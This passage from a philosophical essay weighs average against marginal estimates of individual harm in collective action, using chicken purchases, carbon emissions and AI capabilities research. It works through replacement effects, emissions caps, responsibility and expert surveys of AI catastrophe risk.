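### Crates of chickens

Many philosophers think that people who don't know where a threshold lies can usually rely on the average. The best-known version of the argument, in Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), concerns buying chicken. A butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. So one customer in 25 causes a farm to raise and kill 25 more chickens, and the other 24 make no difference. A customer who doesn't know how many birds the butcher has sold has a 1-in-25 chance of triggering an order for 25, so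 the expected effect of buying one chicken is that one more is raised and killed.

Kagan gets the same number as the share method but rejects the method. He argues that belonging to a group that does harm doesn't show that one's own act had any bad results. He relies instead on the chance of being the customer who triggers the order.

In *A "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" for Climate Change?*, Hiller applies similar reasoning to emissions. Warming may cause damage in steps, but he argues that expected harm will still rise almost linearly with emissions because nobody knows where the steps are.

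The butcher's threshold recurs with every crate. Mösenbacher, in *Können Konsequenzialisten mit Überdeterminiertheit umgehen?*, distinguishes periodic thresholds like this from singular ones. Kagan's example of a village that lives off a small lake fits the singular kind, because catching one fish too many makes the whole stock collapse. The chicken customer must be somewhere in a cycle of 25, so it is natural to give each place in the cycle the same probability. The villager has no such cycle, so she has to decide how likely the threshold is to lie at each level of fishing, and people who equally "have no idea" where it lies can assign those probabilities differently.

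For example, a person may not know even roughly how large the threshold is. Suppose she thinks it is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, 100 and 1,000, or 1,000 and 10,000, and spreads her doubt in the same way within each range. With 100 contributors, the chance of catastrophe is 50% and the average share is 0.5%, but the marginal figure is only about 0.11%. Not knowing where the threshold lies doesn't by itself make the marginal figure equal to the average.

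### Richard's T-shirts

Mark Budolfson (2018) objects in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that people often know enough to see that they are nowhere near a threshold. He imagines a man called Richard who prints 20,000 cheap paper T-shirts every month. Richard always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and a neighbour burns the rest. If he ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next. One extra sale could therefore trigger 5,000 extra shirts, but only if the month's other sales came to exactly 18,000, and the chance of that is far below 1 in 5,000. So an extra customer causes almost no extra printing, even though Richard prints more than one shirt for each one he sells.

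Budolfson thinks real supply chains work much the same way. Supermarkets sell some of their old meat for dog food, and ranchers absorb small price changes by feeding their cattle less. This slack keeps the effect of a single purchase from reaching the farm. He argues that the chance of making a difference depends somewhat on how many other people are involved, but much more on how far the present total is from the next threshold.

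The T-shirt case shows that the average can be badly wrong. Budolfson's critics accept this but deny that most real cases are like it. *Counting Your Chickens* (Isaacs, Lerner and Russell, 2022) starts from an economic estimate that a million extra chicken purchases lead farms to raise about 760,000 extra birds, an average of 0.76 of a bird per purchase. A particular purchase can add far less than that only if others add more, and an ordinary shopper has no reason to think that hers is unusually ineffective. Spread across the United States over a week, the extra million purchases would amount to fewer than three per supermarket.

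Isaacs and colleagues' other argument relies on shoppers' uncertainty about total sales. Suppose a shopper's best guess for the year is 9.6 billion chickens, and she is 95% confident it is within 20 million of the true number. They calculate that even if production rises in large jumps, her purchase adds at least 0.68 of a bird on average, because she can't tell how near the next jump is.

They also argue that slack matters less than it seems to. A shop that always orders a thousand more chickens than it expects to sell still raises and lowers its order with its sales. If messages from shops to farms often get lost, that reduces the effect of one purchase and the effect of a million by the same proportion, and the figure of 760,000 already allows for it.

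Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, adds that slack moves thresholds further apart rather than removing them, which usually gives each one a larger effect. A shopper would need to know both sales and thresholds in detail to be in the position of Richard's customers. But Hedden concedes that a shopper's ignorance doesn't help the argument when someone has arranged for the total to stay well away from the threshold, as Richard may be doing.

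Budolfson is therefore right that nobody can derive the marginal figure from the average by logic alone. The case against eating chicken still holds because economists have evidence of how farms respond to large changes in sales. The estimates for the driver and the researcher also depend on whether there is evidence of that kind.

### How good is the average for the climate?

When a driver burns a litre of petrol, its carbon goes directly into the air, with no step in between where it might go unused. Because warming is close to proportional to cumulative emissions, each tonne adds about as much warming as any other.

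Budolfson's electricity example is less clear. He argues that switching off the lights at home has almost no expected effect on how much power the stations produce, because the change is too small for them to detect. But a grid can't throw away surplus power as Richard throws away shirts, since supply has to match demand from moment to moment. If a million households switch off their lights, the stations burn less fuel, and each household accounts on average for a millionth of the saving.

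The approximation is weaker for the link between temperature and deaths. This link has very many thresholds, because each person who dies of heat would have survived at some lower temperature. Hedden contrasts the climate with an election, where voters can tell from opinion polls roughly how close the result will be. Nobody has similar evidence of how close the next heatwave is to killing one more person. This supports Hiller's view that the steps blur into a smooth rise.

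Deaths can rise smoothly with emissions and still rise faster as emissions grow. If the steps lie closer together in a hotter world, one more tonne does more harm than the average tonne, even though nobody knows where any step is. For example, if deaths rise with the square of total emissions, one more tonne causes twice as many deaths as the average tonne.

Cullity's estimate of a quarter of a death avoids this problem only because he assumes a constant 300,000 deaths a year per degree of warming. This makes deaths proportional to warming, so his average and marginal figures must be equal. If deaths rose with the square of emissions but reached the same total, his 0.27 of a death would become 0.54.

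Bressler's 2021 curve bends more sharply than that. At 4.1°C of warming, one further degree adds about 3 million deaths a year, nearly three times the average of 1.1 million per degree. At 2°C, the average is only about 50,000 per degree. Judging by Bressler's figures for the deaths from an extra million tonnes, one further degree at that point would add about 375,000, more than seven times the average. The ratio is so high partly because a drop in cold deaths offsets most of the heat deaths at moderate warming, which keeps the total, and so the average, low.

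For the climate, the average is probably right to within a factor of ten, and it is more likely to be too low than too high. Even an error that large wouldn't reduce a fraction of a death to zero. Estimators can also avoid using an average by running a climate model twice, with and without the emissions in question, as Baldassare and colleagues did for each company they studied. Their simplified model, FaIR, responds smoothly to even a tiny change in emissions. This method accounts for the bend in the curve, but it can't test whether the real climate responds as smoothly.

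### Which case is AI?

For AI, nothing corresponds to the economists' figure for chickens. Nobody has watched the number of capabilities researchers rise by 1% and measured what happened to the risk of an AI catastrophe. The total risk doesn't settle the matter either, because a 10% risk with 100,000 contributors fits very different views of where the threshold lies:

| Where the threshold lies | Average share | Effect of one more researcher |
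|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 1,000,000 contributors | 8,200 deaths | 8,200 deaths |
| 10% chance that it is below 100,000, with its order of magnitude unknown; otherwise beyond reach | 8,200 deaths | about 710 deaths |
| 10% chance that it is below 50,000; otherwise beyond reach | 8,200 deaths | none |
| Equally likely to be anywhere from 90,001 to 190,000 | 8,200 deaths | 82,000 deaths |

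The figure of 710 comes from the earlier logarithmic curve. Someone who thought all four views equally likely would put one researcher's effect at about 23,000 deaths, nearly three times the average share. Views on which the threshold is close therefore raise the estimate a lot, even when they have only a modest probability.

There is some reason to expect one more researcher's effect to be close to the average share. A company that wants to release the most powerful system it can still control will try to stop just short of the point where it would lose control. If it misjudges that point slightly, a small amount of extra progress could be enough to make it lose control. A cautious company would behave more like Richard and keep well away from the threshold, so one more researcher there would add very little risk. But if every company were this cautious, the total risk would also be low,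 so anyone who accepts the 10% can't assume that they all are.

Diminishing returns can make one more researcher's effect smaller than the average share. When thousands of people work on the same problem, some find the same trick, and others wait for chips that a colleague is using. If 1% more researchers produced only 0.5% more risk, one more researcher would cause 4,100 expected deaths instead of 8,200.

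But even if research has diminishing returns, the danger it adds may not diminish in the same way. Suppose doubling the workforce makes the best system only 10% more powerful. If systems become dangerous at 5% above the present level, that increase is more than enough to reach the threshold.

### If the outcome is already settled

A researcher may believe that AI will kill everyone whether or not she works on it, or that it will kill nobody. If either is true, her work doesn't change the number of deaths. Hiller likewise accepts that if a climate catastrophe were coming whatever any individual did, the average share would not give one person's effect. But he replies that catastrophes can be more or less severe, that delaying one is worth something, and that nobody can be sure one is coming.

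His reply about uncertainty also works for AI. If nine of the ten percentage points of risk come from scenarios where no plausible change in the workforce would help, the remaining point still depends on what people do. Dividing that point among 100,000 contributors gives 820 deaths each.

Even a very short delay to a global catastrophe adds up across everyone alive. In *Collective Action, Climate Change, and the Ethical Significance of Futility*, Budolfson imagines that an asteroid is about to destroy the Earth, and that each person who travels to Kansas and fires a ray gun at it delays the end by a thousandth of a second. He thinks nobody has to spend a week of their remaining time on something so trivial. But a thousandth of a second for each of 8.2 billion people adds up to about 95 days of life. By the same arithmetic, a researcher who brings an inevitable catastrophe forward by 53 minutes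 takes away more than 800,000 years of life. A count of deaths doesn't include this loss, because everyone dies either way.

A claim that the outcome is "settled" should also state how many resignations would leave it unchanged. If the threshold lies below 50 and there are 100 contributors, neither one resignation nor forty would achieve anything. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a blog post by Chappell, makes a related point about buying meat, that the strongest arguments for the futility of one person's restraint apply equally to a group of like-minded people. A researcher who says that her own resignation would be futile should therefore expect the same if a small group resigned together. A law that stopped all 100 contributors would still prevent the catastrophe.

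### Very unequal contributors

An average also hides differences between people. State of the Planet (2021), Columbia University's climate magazine, reports that the 4,434 tonnes Bressler links to one death equal the lifetime emissions of 3.5 Americans or 146.2 Nigerians. That makes the average American's effect about 42 times the average Nigerian's. According to Odenbaugh's *This American Life* (2011), Nolt uses mean American emissions and ignores the "porousness" of nations. But few Americans emit the average amount, since some fly every week and others have never owned a car.

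A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same harm whoever emits it, so a person whose emissions differ from the national average can easily replace that average with an estimate from her own fuel bills and flights.

A researcher can't look up her own contribution the way she can check her fuel use on a bill. Suppose that a tenth of the 100,000 contributors account for nine-tenths of the 820 million expected deaths. Each of those 10,000 then accounts for 73,800 deaths, and each of the others for about 910. The average is still 8,200, although no individual's share is close to that. A newcomer who can't tell which group she will belong to should still use the average, because a one-in-ten chance of 73,800 and a nine-in-ten chance of about 910 give an expected value of 8,200. After a few years, she will probably have a better idea. An engineer who is by then fairly sure that her influence is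 typical should use a figure closer to 910.

Researchers' effects on risk can differ in direction as well as size. A researcher working on capabilities may lower the risk by discovering something that makes AI systems easier to inspect. Everyone's emissions add carbon to the air, so the climate average doesn't combine harmful and helpful contributions as an average across researchers can.

### Heads, chips and AI workers

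Dividing by the number of researchers made more sense when people did nearly all the research. In 2026, AI systems do a growing part of it and computing power limits how fast the field can move, and both changes affect the number to divide by.

Suppose that AI systems do as much work on the dangerous technology as another 900,000 people would. If we count them as contributors, the researcher's part of the work falls from one in 100,000 to one in a million, and her share of the deaths falls from 8,200 to 820. But the AI systems do this work because people built them and set their tasks. If we assign the AI systems' share to those people, the human total returns to 820 million deaths and the average to 8,200. The share method has no rule for choosing between these two counts, just as it has none for the credit due to investors.

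Computing power is another possible denominator. If a team of ten directs 1% of all the computing that goes into the dangerous system, each member directs a thousandth of the total, and their share is 820,000 deaths. Dividing by headcount gives the same person a share of 8,200. It also gives a full share to a colleague who fixes the payroll software and directs none of the computing.

The marginal method avoids the choice because it doesn't require a list of contributors. It does require an estimate of how progress depends on people and chips together. Suppose that 1% more researchers speed up the work by 0.3%, and 1% more computing power speeds it up by 0.7%. One more person among 100,000 then brings a ten-year project forward by about 16 minutes, instead of the average share of 53 minutes. At 9,400 deaths per hour, that is about 2,500 expected deaths. An executive who secures 1% more chips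 for the whole field brings the project forward by about 25 days.

If chips were the only limit on research, an extra researcher could change the outcome only by getting more out of the chips already in use. Someone with a good idea about how to train a model might still have a large effect, especially if the improved model then does research itself, because each later step would also come sooner. But researchers would have almost no effect if an AI system could do their work just as well. Automation therefore makes the average share a less accurate estimate of any particular person's effect, even if the total risk stays the same.

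## Do other people's choices reduce one person's share?

One person's decision to contribute often changes what other people do, and the sums so far leave this out. If a driver buys less petrol, the price falls very slightly and other people buy a little more. If a researcher turns down a job, the company will probably offer it to someone else. In both cases, governments may also step in before the contribution does any harm.

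### Fuel that somebody else burns

Garvey mentions the comforting thought that if you didn't drive an SUV, someone else might. This is more plausible for the fuel than for the car. Suppose that when the price of oil falls by 1%, producers pump 0.5% less and buyers use 0.5% more. Other people then burn half of what one person saves. With these invented figures, an average American's lifetime emissions would cause about 0.085 deaths instead of Bressler's 0.17.

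The philosopher Benjamin Hale (2011), in *Nonrenewable Resources and the Inevitability of Outcomes*, argues that other people will eventually burn all the oil that one person leaves unused. At least a trillion barrels remain in the ground, he writes, and burning them would release about 115 billion tons of carbon. People will keep extracting oil as long as there is demand for it and they can make a profit. He relies on economist Harold Hotelling's rule, which predicts that owners of an exhaustible resource will time their sales to earn the most from the whole stock. Weaker demand today would therefore change the price and timing of sales, but not the total.

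Hale thinks this makes oil a harder case than meat. If enough people stop eating meat, farmers raise fewer animals, but oil that nobody burns this year can still be burned next year. Even a large group that cut its oil use would achieve nothing unless almost everyone joined, because the rest would burn what the group had saved.

Hale also denies that delaying the harm is worth anything. Suppose carbon dioxide reaches 1,000 parts per million in 2110 instead of 2100. If the atmosphere takes 20,000 years to recover, it will recover in 22,110 instead of 22,100. The bad period starts and ends ten years later, so it lasts just as long.

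Hiller answers in *A “Famine, Affluence, and Morality” for Climate Change?* that delaying emissions still helps, because slower warming is easier to adapt to and may cause natural carbon stores to release less gas. He also points out that nobody can be sure total emissions are fixed. Unless a driver is certain that driving less makes no difference, her emissions still do some expected harm.

Hiller is right about delay, because Hale's sum is based on years of heat, regardless of who lives through them. If growing wealth lowers the number of deaths from a given amount of heat by 1% a year, postponing a lifetime's emissions by ten years prevents about a tenth of the deaths, or 0.017 out of 0.17. That is a small part of the estimate, so whether the total is fixed matters more.

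Hale concedes much of the case that other people's choices reduce one person's share. He expects people to go on burning fossil fuels until they run out or become too expensive to compete. If cheap batteries make the last oilfields worthless, a litre saved today may stay underground for good, though he notes that owners who foresee this have a reason to pump faster. He compares the climate to a broken clock, which is no more broken in 1,001 pieces than in 1,000, but if each piece stood for a death, the extra piece would matter as much as any other.

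Hale still thinks there are limits on what people may burn fuel for. He thinks they should ask whether those affected could accept a particular use. They might accept building clinics, for instance, but not shipping luxury goods.

### Emissions under a cap

A law can fix total emissions more firmly than the size of an oilfield does. Under a cap-and-trade scheme, a government issues a limited number of allowances, and a power company must hand one in for each tonne it emits. If a household switches off its lights, the power company needs fewer allowances and can sell the spare ones to another polluter. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pushing emissions down in one place makes them rise somewhere else.

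Founders Pledge, which recommends charities to donors, took account of this in its 2020 *Climate & lifestyle report*. It reported that avoiding one tonne in the European Union's scheme reduced total emissions by only 0.4 tonnes, and it expected this reduction to fall to zero by 2023 if policy stayed the same. Under a completely firm cap, charging an electric car from a coal-fired grid adds nothing to total emissions, because somebody else has to emit less.

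There is some evidence that companies pass on the allowances they save. Akey, Appel and colleagues (2024) studied firms in the European scheme that had promised to cut their emissions. The firms handed in fewer allowances, which suggests that they kept their promises, but they sold more to others, so total emissions may not have changed. This is a problem for Baldassare and colleagues' estimate of the lives that companies could save by keeping such promises, because under a firm cap some of those lives may depend on what the buyers of a company's allowances do.

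A cap affects only the emissions it covers. Electricity accounted for 20–25% of emissions in the capped places that Founders Pledge examined. If a firm cap covers a quarter of someone's emissions, the estimate falls from 0.17 deaths to about 0.13. A government can tighten a cap more easily if people already emit less than it allows, so someone who saves electricity may still have a small effect on the next cap, even if she has none on the current one.

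### The job somebody else takes

Labour isn't stored in the ground for later use. If a capabilities researcher stays away, her company has to find another person, who may not be as good. Let *r* be the probability that someone replaces her and *q* the fraction of her work that the replacement does. Her net contribution, as a fraction of her work, is

1 − *r* × *q*

If there is a 90% chance that someone else would take the job, and that person would do 90% of the work she would have done, then on average 81% of her work would happen without her. Declining the job would prevent only the other 19%, so her share falls from 8,200 deaths to about 1,560.

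| Chance of replacement (*r*) | Fraction of the work done (*q*) | Net contribution | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100% | 8,200 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 55% | 4,510 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 19% | 1,560 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 10% | 800 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | −8% | −660 |

When *r* and *q* are both high, small changes in them have a large effect on the result. Raising each from 0.9 to 0.95 halves it, and nobody can estimate them that precisely. The last row is for a replacement who would add more risk than she does, perhaps by being more talented or less careful. On those figures, she saves 660 lives by taking the job.

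A researcher's worries about AI affect the sum only if they change what she does at work. People who are worried about AI sometimes say they should stay in capabilities research because someone who doesn't care about the danger would replace them if they left. But if a worried researcher trains the same models on the same schedule as an indifferent colleague would, her *q* is about 1.

The chance of replacement depends on how the company hires. If a company has decided to fill fifty posts, it will go to the next name on its list, so *r* is close to 1. But *r* is close to zero at a company that hires everyone who is good enough, because it will end up with one person fewer. OpenAI, which reportedly plans to grow to about 8,000 staff, looks more like the first kind. Even then, filling a post takes time, and if it stays empty for six months of a ten-year career, that alone accounts for a twentieth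 of her share, or 410 deaths.

The researcher's net contribution also depends on what the replacement would otherwise have done. If the replacement comes from a rival company, the field as a whole gains nobody until the rival fills his old post. If half of all replacements come from other capabilities jobs, and companies fill the posts they leave on the same terms, the researcher's net contribution rises from 19% to about 32%, or from 1,560 deaths to about 2,600.

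Declining the job could do harm if the replacement would otherwise have worked on safety. On the logarithmic curve for safety careers, one more safety researcher prevents about 48,000 deaths. If that figure were right and nobody took over the safety work, a 4% chance of drawing someone out of safety research would more than cancel the 1,560 deaths. The curve is too speculative to rely on, but it shows how much the replacement's alternative work could matter.

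There is little evidence about how scarce good capabilities researchers are. CSET counted about 519,000 AI development workers in the United States, which suggests that most posts would attract plenty of applicants. But high pay suggests that good researchers are scarce. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, mentions six-to-seven-figure salaries at OpenAI. A company has little reason to pay a million dollars to someone it could replace almost perfectly for a fifth of that, although it may also be paying to keep its secrets from rivals.

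The upheaval at Google DeepMind is weaker evidence. Demis Hassabis stepped down as its chief executive in August 2026 and became chairman, but Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, traces the lab's troubles to problems that began before then. The case therefore doesn't show how losing a leading researcher affects a lab. It seems reasonable to use a high *r* for most researchers and a much lower *q* for the few whose ideas set a project's direction.

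Companies also find it harder to replace many researchers at once. If one researcher refuses, the job goes to the next person on their list of candidates, but if 10,000 refused, companies would have to go much further down the list. A group that refuses together can therefore prevent more deaths than the sum of what each member would prevent by refusing alone.

None of this makes the work less dangerous. Cullity distinguishes causing harm from making a difference to it. If you throw a brick through a window and someone else throws another a moment later, you broke the window, even though it would have been broken anyway. He thinks both can matter morally. The figure of 1,560 measures only the difference a researcher makes, so she can't use it to show that her work played a small part in a catastrophe.

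### Governments, managers and victims

Other people's later choices also affect how much harm a contribution does. Cullity gives the example of noise, which makes aggressive people slightly more likely to become violent. Suppose someone's noise is the final provocation that leads a stranger to assault his neighbour. The attacker bears most of the responsibility, so it would be unreasonable to ask as much of the noisy person as of someone who had poisoned a well.

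Cullity therefore thinks two quantities are not enough to judge an action: the expected harm and the cost of avoiding it. He adds the person's degree of responsibility for any harm that follows. For emissions, he lists four reasons to think it is comparatively low:

- The emitter adds a tiny amount to a large threat that already exists.
- People know about the threat and can protect themselves, which would make the added risk much smaller.
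- Governments could remove the threat, and would have to go on failing to do so for a thousand years before his estimate of the harm came true.
- Poor people are the most exposed, largely because of injustices that the emitter didn't create.

Cullity doesn't think these reasons excuse the emitter completely. If a hostage-taker threatens to hurt his hostage if you speak, and you speak anyway, you have something to answer for even though he is fully responsible for what he does. But these reasons leave Cullity unsure whether one person's emissions cause enough expected harm to make it wrong not to offset them.

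The estimate depends on how likely those later choices are. If your noise has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a killing, it causes a millionth of an expected death, however guilty the killer would be. A good estimate already includes the chance that governments act and that people protect themselves. Bressler's figure of 0.17, for instance, allows for people protecting themselves better from heat as they grow richer, which removes about two-thirds of the harm. Reducing the figure further because those people are also responsible would count their choices twice.

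An AI developer can make the same mistake. After she has done her work, her managers could still prevent a catastrophe by refusing to release the system, regulators by forbidding it, and users by declining to give it access to anything important. Suppose there is a 40% chance that her field builds a system able to kill everyone, a 50% chance that managers release it anyway, and a 50% chance that regulators fail to stop them. Multiplying these gives the 10% risk used to calculate her figure of 8,200 deaths. If she then divides that figure by four because managers and regulators share the responsibility, she gets 2,050, which is too low because the 10% already includes the chance that they prevent the disaster.

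The researcher has a reason to lower the figure if other people become more likely to act. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies petitioned the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" development. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has also said he expects developers to slow down voluntarily. If she lowers her estimate of the total risk from 10% to 8% because of news like this, her share falls to 6,560 expected deaths.

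Three of Cullity's four reasons apply less well to the AI researcher. People can buy air conditioners or move to a cooler place, but hardly anyone can protect themselves from an event that kills everybody. Poverty wouldn't explain who died, since the rich would die too. And governments might have only a few years to act, whereas Cullity's thousand-year estimate assumes that governments miss one opportunity after another for centuries. The fourth reason still applies, because she adds to a threat that already exists, though her share of it is one in 100,000 rather than one in two billion.

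Cullity also accepts that responsibility stops mattering when the expected harm is large enough. We may have to prevent a great harm if we can do so with little sacrifice, even if we did nothing to create it. He isn't sure a quarter of a death is enough. Thousands of expected deaths would be a much stronger case.

Other people's reactions can also make one person's effect larger. If progress at an AI researcher's company frightens a rival into working faster, she has sped up both companies. Suppose her career brings the dangerous system forward by 53 minutes and the rival's reaction adds another 20. At 9,400 deaths an hour, her share rises from 8,200 deaths to about 11,400.

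### London's coal fires

Many people think the right response to climate change is political, and that worrying about one's own emissions is a mistake. Cullity calls this the deflection argument and illustrates it with London, where householders heated their homes with coal for generations and the smoke contributed to the city's smogs. He cites an estimate that the Great Smog of 1952 caused 12,000 extra deaths. According to the argument, the complaint on behalf of the dead was against legislators, who passed the Clean Air Act only in 1956. Until then, a householder who supported such a law could reasonably keep lighting coal fires.

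Supporting the law did not reduce the smoke from that fire. If two million households had contributed equally, each one's share of the 12,000 deaths would have been 0.006, whether or not the householder had written to a member of parliament. The argument is about what people should do, so even if it is right, the estimate stays the same.

Cullity partly agrees. When a group is doing something worthwhile, people have a reason to join in even if their own part makes no significant difference. Someone who cheats on her taxes probably doesn't cause any hospital to close, but she unfairly leaves others to pay. Supporting climate laws is a worthwhile joint effort of this kind. But people also have a separate reason to avoid doing harm, so a person who votes for climate laws still has to justify her emissions.

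He also thinks the argument overlooks other joint efforts, such as people paying to offset their emissions. By his figures, 400,000 people each paying $500 a year would together prevent 100,000 deaths. Over forty years that comes to $8 billion, or $80,000 per death, without counting the many other people they would spare from serious harm. Someone asked to join can't excuse herself by saying that her part is tiny. If twenty people can save a man from a burning building by working together, none of them is justified in making only a twentieth of the effort.

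Political work may still do more good per dollar or per hour than personal restraint. Founders Pledge estimated that the climate charities it recommends, some of which campaign for new policies, had averted emissions for less than $10 a tonne. At Bressler's newer rate, that is less than about $73,000 per death averted. A person could reasonably put most of her effort into political work, but its benefits would not reduce the harm from her driving.

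The employees who signed the July petition could also use the deflection argument to justify continuing capabilities work until a law requires everyone to stop. Four years passed between the Great Smog and the Clean Air Act. If AI regulation took as long, a researcher's work during those four years of a ten-year career would account for 3,280 deaths by the share method, or about 620 after allowing for replacement at 0.9 and 0.9. Signing the petition may prevent more deaths than that, but she could sign it and also change jobs. A skilled engineer can usually find other well-paid work, whereas a London householder without a coal fire would have been cold.

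### Whether to quit

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he urged other AI researchers to think twice about their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before he would have received his company shares. His colleague Evan Hubinger agreed with him about the danger but stayed. Security experts quoted in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* called for tighter oversight.

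A common reason for staying at an AI company is that one resignation changes little. *If Anyone Builds It* describes an OpenAI researcher who believes in the danger but reasons that if she left, OpenAI would probably destroy the world anyway, and if OpenAI closed, Google would do it. She would also give up a large salary. The supplement argues that this doesn't explain most researchers' behaviour. It puts more weight on wishful thinking, a culture that has grown used to enormous risks, and people who accept the arguments without really feeling that they are true.

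"It will happen anyway" is true only if *r* and *q* are both about 1. This is especially doubtful for people who start something new. Someone who founds another AI company isn't filling a vacancy, and the new company may make the others hurry. Elon Musk used this argument in 2025, when he said that AI was "happening whether I do it or not" and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator.

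A public resignation can also have effects unrelated to the lost labour. Coxon's post reached a very large audience. Nobody has shown that the publicity lowered the risk, but if it did so by a hundredth of a percentage point, it prevented 820,000 expected deaths, a hundred times the share of 8,200. A quiet resignation would not attract that attention, and the tenth public one would probably attract much less than the first.

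The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the opposite choice and joined Anthropic, though he shares many of Coxon's fears. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) estimates a double-digit percentage chance that this technology destroys humanity's whole future. He also thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He took the job to help decide the character and values of Anthropic's AI, Claude, which is not capabilities research.

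Carlsmith says that employees should by default expect to strengthen whatever their institution is doing. If it makes the world worse, so will they, unless their own work does enough good to offset this. Whether a capabilities researcher adds or prevents expected deaths therefore depends on the company's overall effect. If a company with 2,000 employees raises the risk by 0.2 percentage points, the average employee adds 8,200 expected deaths. If the company lowers the risk by the same amount, perhaps by setting a good example or sharing its safety research, the average employee prevents 8,200.

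Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He feels worse when he imagines the AI industry without it. But he warns that this thought experiment has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, which is the replacement question applied to a whole company. Some of them might be doing useful safety work in governments, non-profits or rival companies.

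He is much firmer about superintelligence. He argues that the benefits of advanced AI do not currently justify the risk of building it. This is probably true, he thinks, even for someone who cares only about people now alive, because waiting at least a few years would be better for them. In his view, a company could be justified in trying only because somebody else will build it otherwise. He would like governments and companies to agree that nobody builds it until people understand far better how to build it safely. Without such an agreement, he doesn't think Anthropic should shut down on its own, since some of its rivals say they will go ahead whatever anyone else does.

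The replacement formula shows how much that reason can excuse. Suppose five companies contribute equally to a 10% risk, so each one's share is two percentage points, or 164 million expected deaths. If one company stops and the others make up 80% of its work, its decision still prevents about 33 million expected deaths. To justify carrying on, the company's work would have to displace almost only more dangerous work by its rivals, or do enough good in other ways to outweigh those deaths.

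Greg Colbourn commented under Carlsmith's essay that it read like a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic. He argued that Carlsmith had ignored the obvious alternative of opposing the companies from outside by working for an international treaty, perhaps as a lobbyist or diplomat. Richard Yetter Chappell defended Carlsmith, saying that he and Colbourn simply disagreed about the strength of the arguments on each side. But Colbourn has a point, because showing that a job does more good than harm doesn't show that it does more good than campaigning would. Carlsmith accepts that he might do more valuable work elsewhere, but chose not to set out his reasoning about that.

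Other commenters asked about his suggestion that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race. Michael Dickens asked what conditions would make that the right choice. Michaël Trazzi asked whether investors would replace the chief executive, Dario Amodei, with someone who would maximise profits. He noted that, as of November 2024, a separate trust controlled three of the five board seats, so investors couldn't do this directly, although a large enough majority of shareholders might first change the trust's powers. If they could, even the head of the company would have to allow for *r* and *q* when estimating what his own refusal would achieve.

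## Are the two estimates equally well supported?

Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, and informed people give answers that differ by a factor of thousands. Every figure in the estimate for the researcher depends on that probability. The estimate for the driver also has gaps, but none of its inputs is as uncertain.

### What each sum is built on

A driver can work out her emissions from her fuel bills. The estimate of warming per tonne comes from physics, and scientists can check it against the past. People have emitted about 2.5 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide since 1850. At roughly one degree for every two trillion tonnes, that should have warmed the world by about 1.25°C, which is close to the measured warming.

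The evidence linking temperature to deaths is weaker, and Bressler's 2021 range for one tonne includes negative numbers. But the Climate Impact Lab had 399 million recorded deaths to work from. Most of the guesswork is about the future. Nobody has data on how rich Nigeria will be in 2150, and Bressler's newer figure nearly triples if growing wealth gives people no extra protection from heat. How much protection wealth will give is also a matter of judgement, though economists can observe what people do when they can first afford an air conditioner.

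The best-supported number in the researcher's sum is the 8.2 billion people who could die. The number of contributors ranges from 20,000 to 1.6 million, depending on who is counted, and the probability is a judgement about an event that has never happened.

Mistakes in the climate sum will also be easier to find than mistakes in the AI sum. If the warming per tonne is wrong, temperatures over the next few decades will show it. Suppose someone thinks the risk of an AI catastrophe this century is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. If the century passes safely, that alone should raise her confidence in the 1% figure only from 50% to about 52%, because a safe century was likely on either view. She could learn more from near misses or from progress in controlling AI systems, but she would have to judge what those meant.

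### What people say when asked

In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Changing the wording made little difference. The median was 5% for three of the four versions of the question and 10% for the other, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

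The result depends much more on who answers. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard began, organisers asked the audience a similar question, and the mean answer was 50.5%. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried than most.

With 100,000 contributors, the researchers' median answer of 5% gives 4,100 expected deaths per contributor, and their mean of 16.2% gives about 13,300. Someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean, because expected deaths are an average. But a minority of very high answers pulls the mean up, and anyone who thinks those answers are wrong will prefer a figure nearer the median.

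Some individual estimates are very high. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 99.9% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, 46% from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, 20% from the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and effectively zero from others. These figures are hard to compare because many are undated, and "doom" can mean either that everyone dies or that everyone lives on under the control of machines.

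The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asks more precise questions. Its standing panel includes 339 AI experts. In the newest published round, from May and June 2026, it asked how likely an AI catastrophe is, meaning one in which more than 10% of people alive die within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answer as 2% by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid.

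An event that barely met this definition would kill 820 million people. A 10% chance of such an event means at least 82 million expected deaths, or 820 for each of 100,000 contributors. The 2% chance means at least 164 each. If the catastrophe killed everyone, these figures would be ten times as high.

The difference between the two answers may be more useful than either of them. There was hardly any published work on whether building AI sooner makes it more dangerous, and here the median expert puts the difference between slow and rapid progress at eight percentage points. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that this is because faster progress leaves governments and everyone else less time to adapt. But part of the difference may come from how powerful the systems are rather than how soon they arrive, since by 2030 AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical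 work in the rapid scenario and is still a capable assistant in the slow one.

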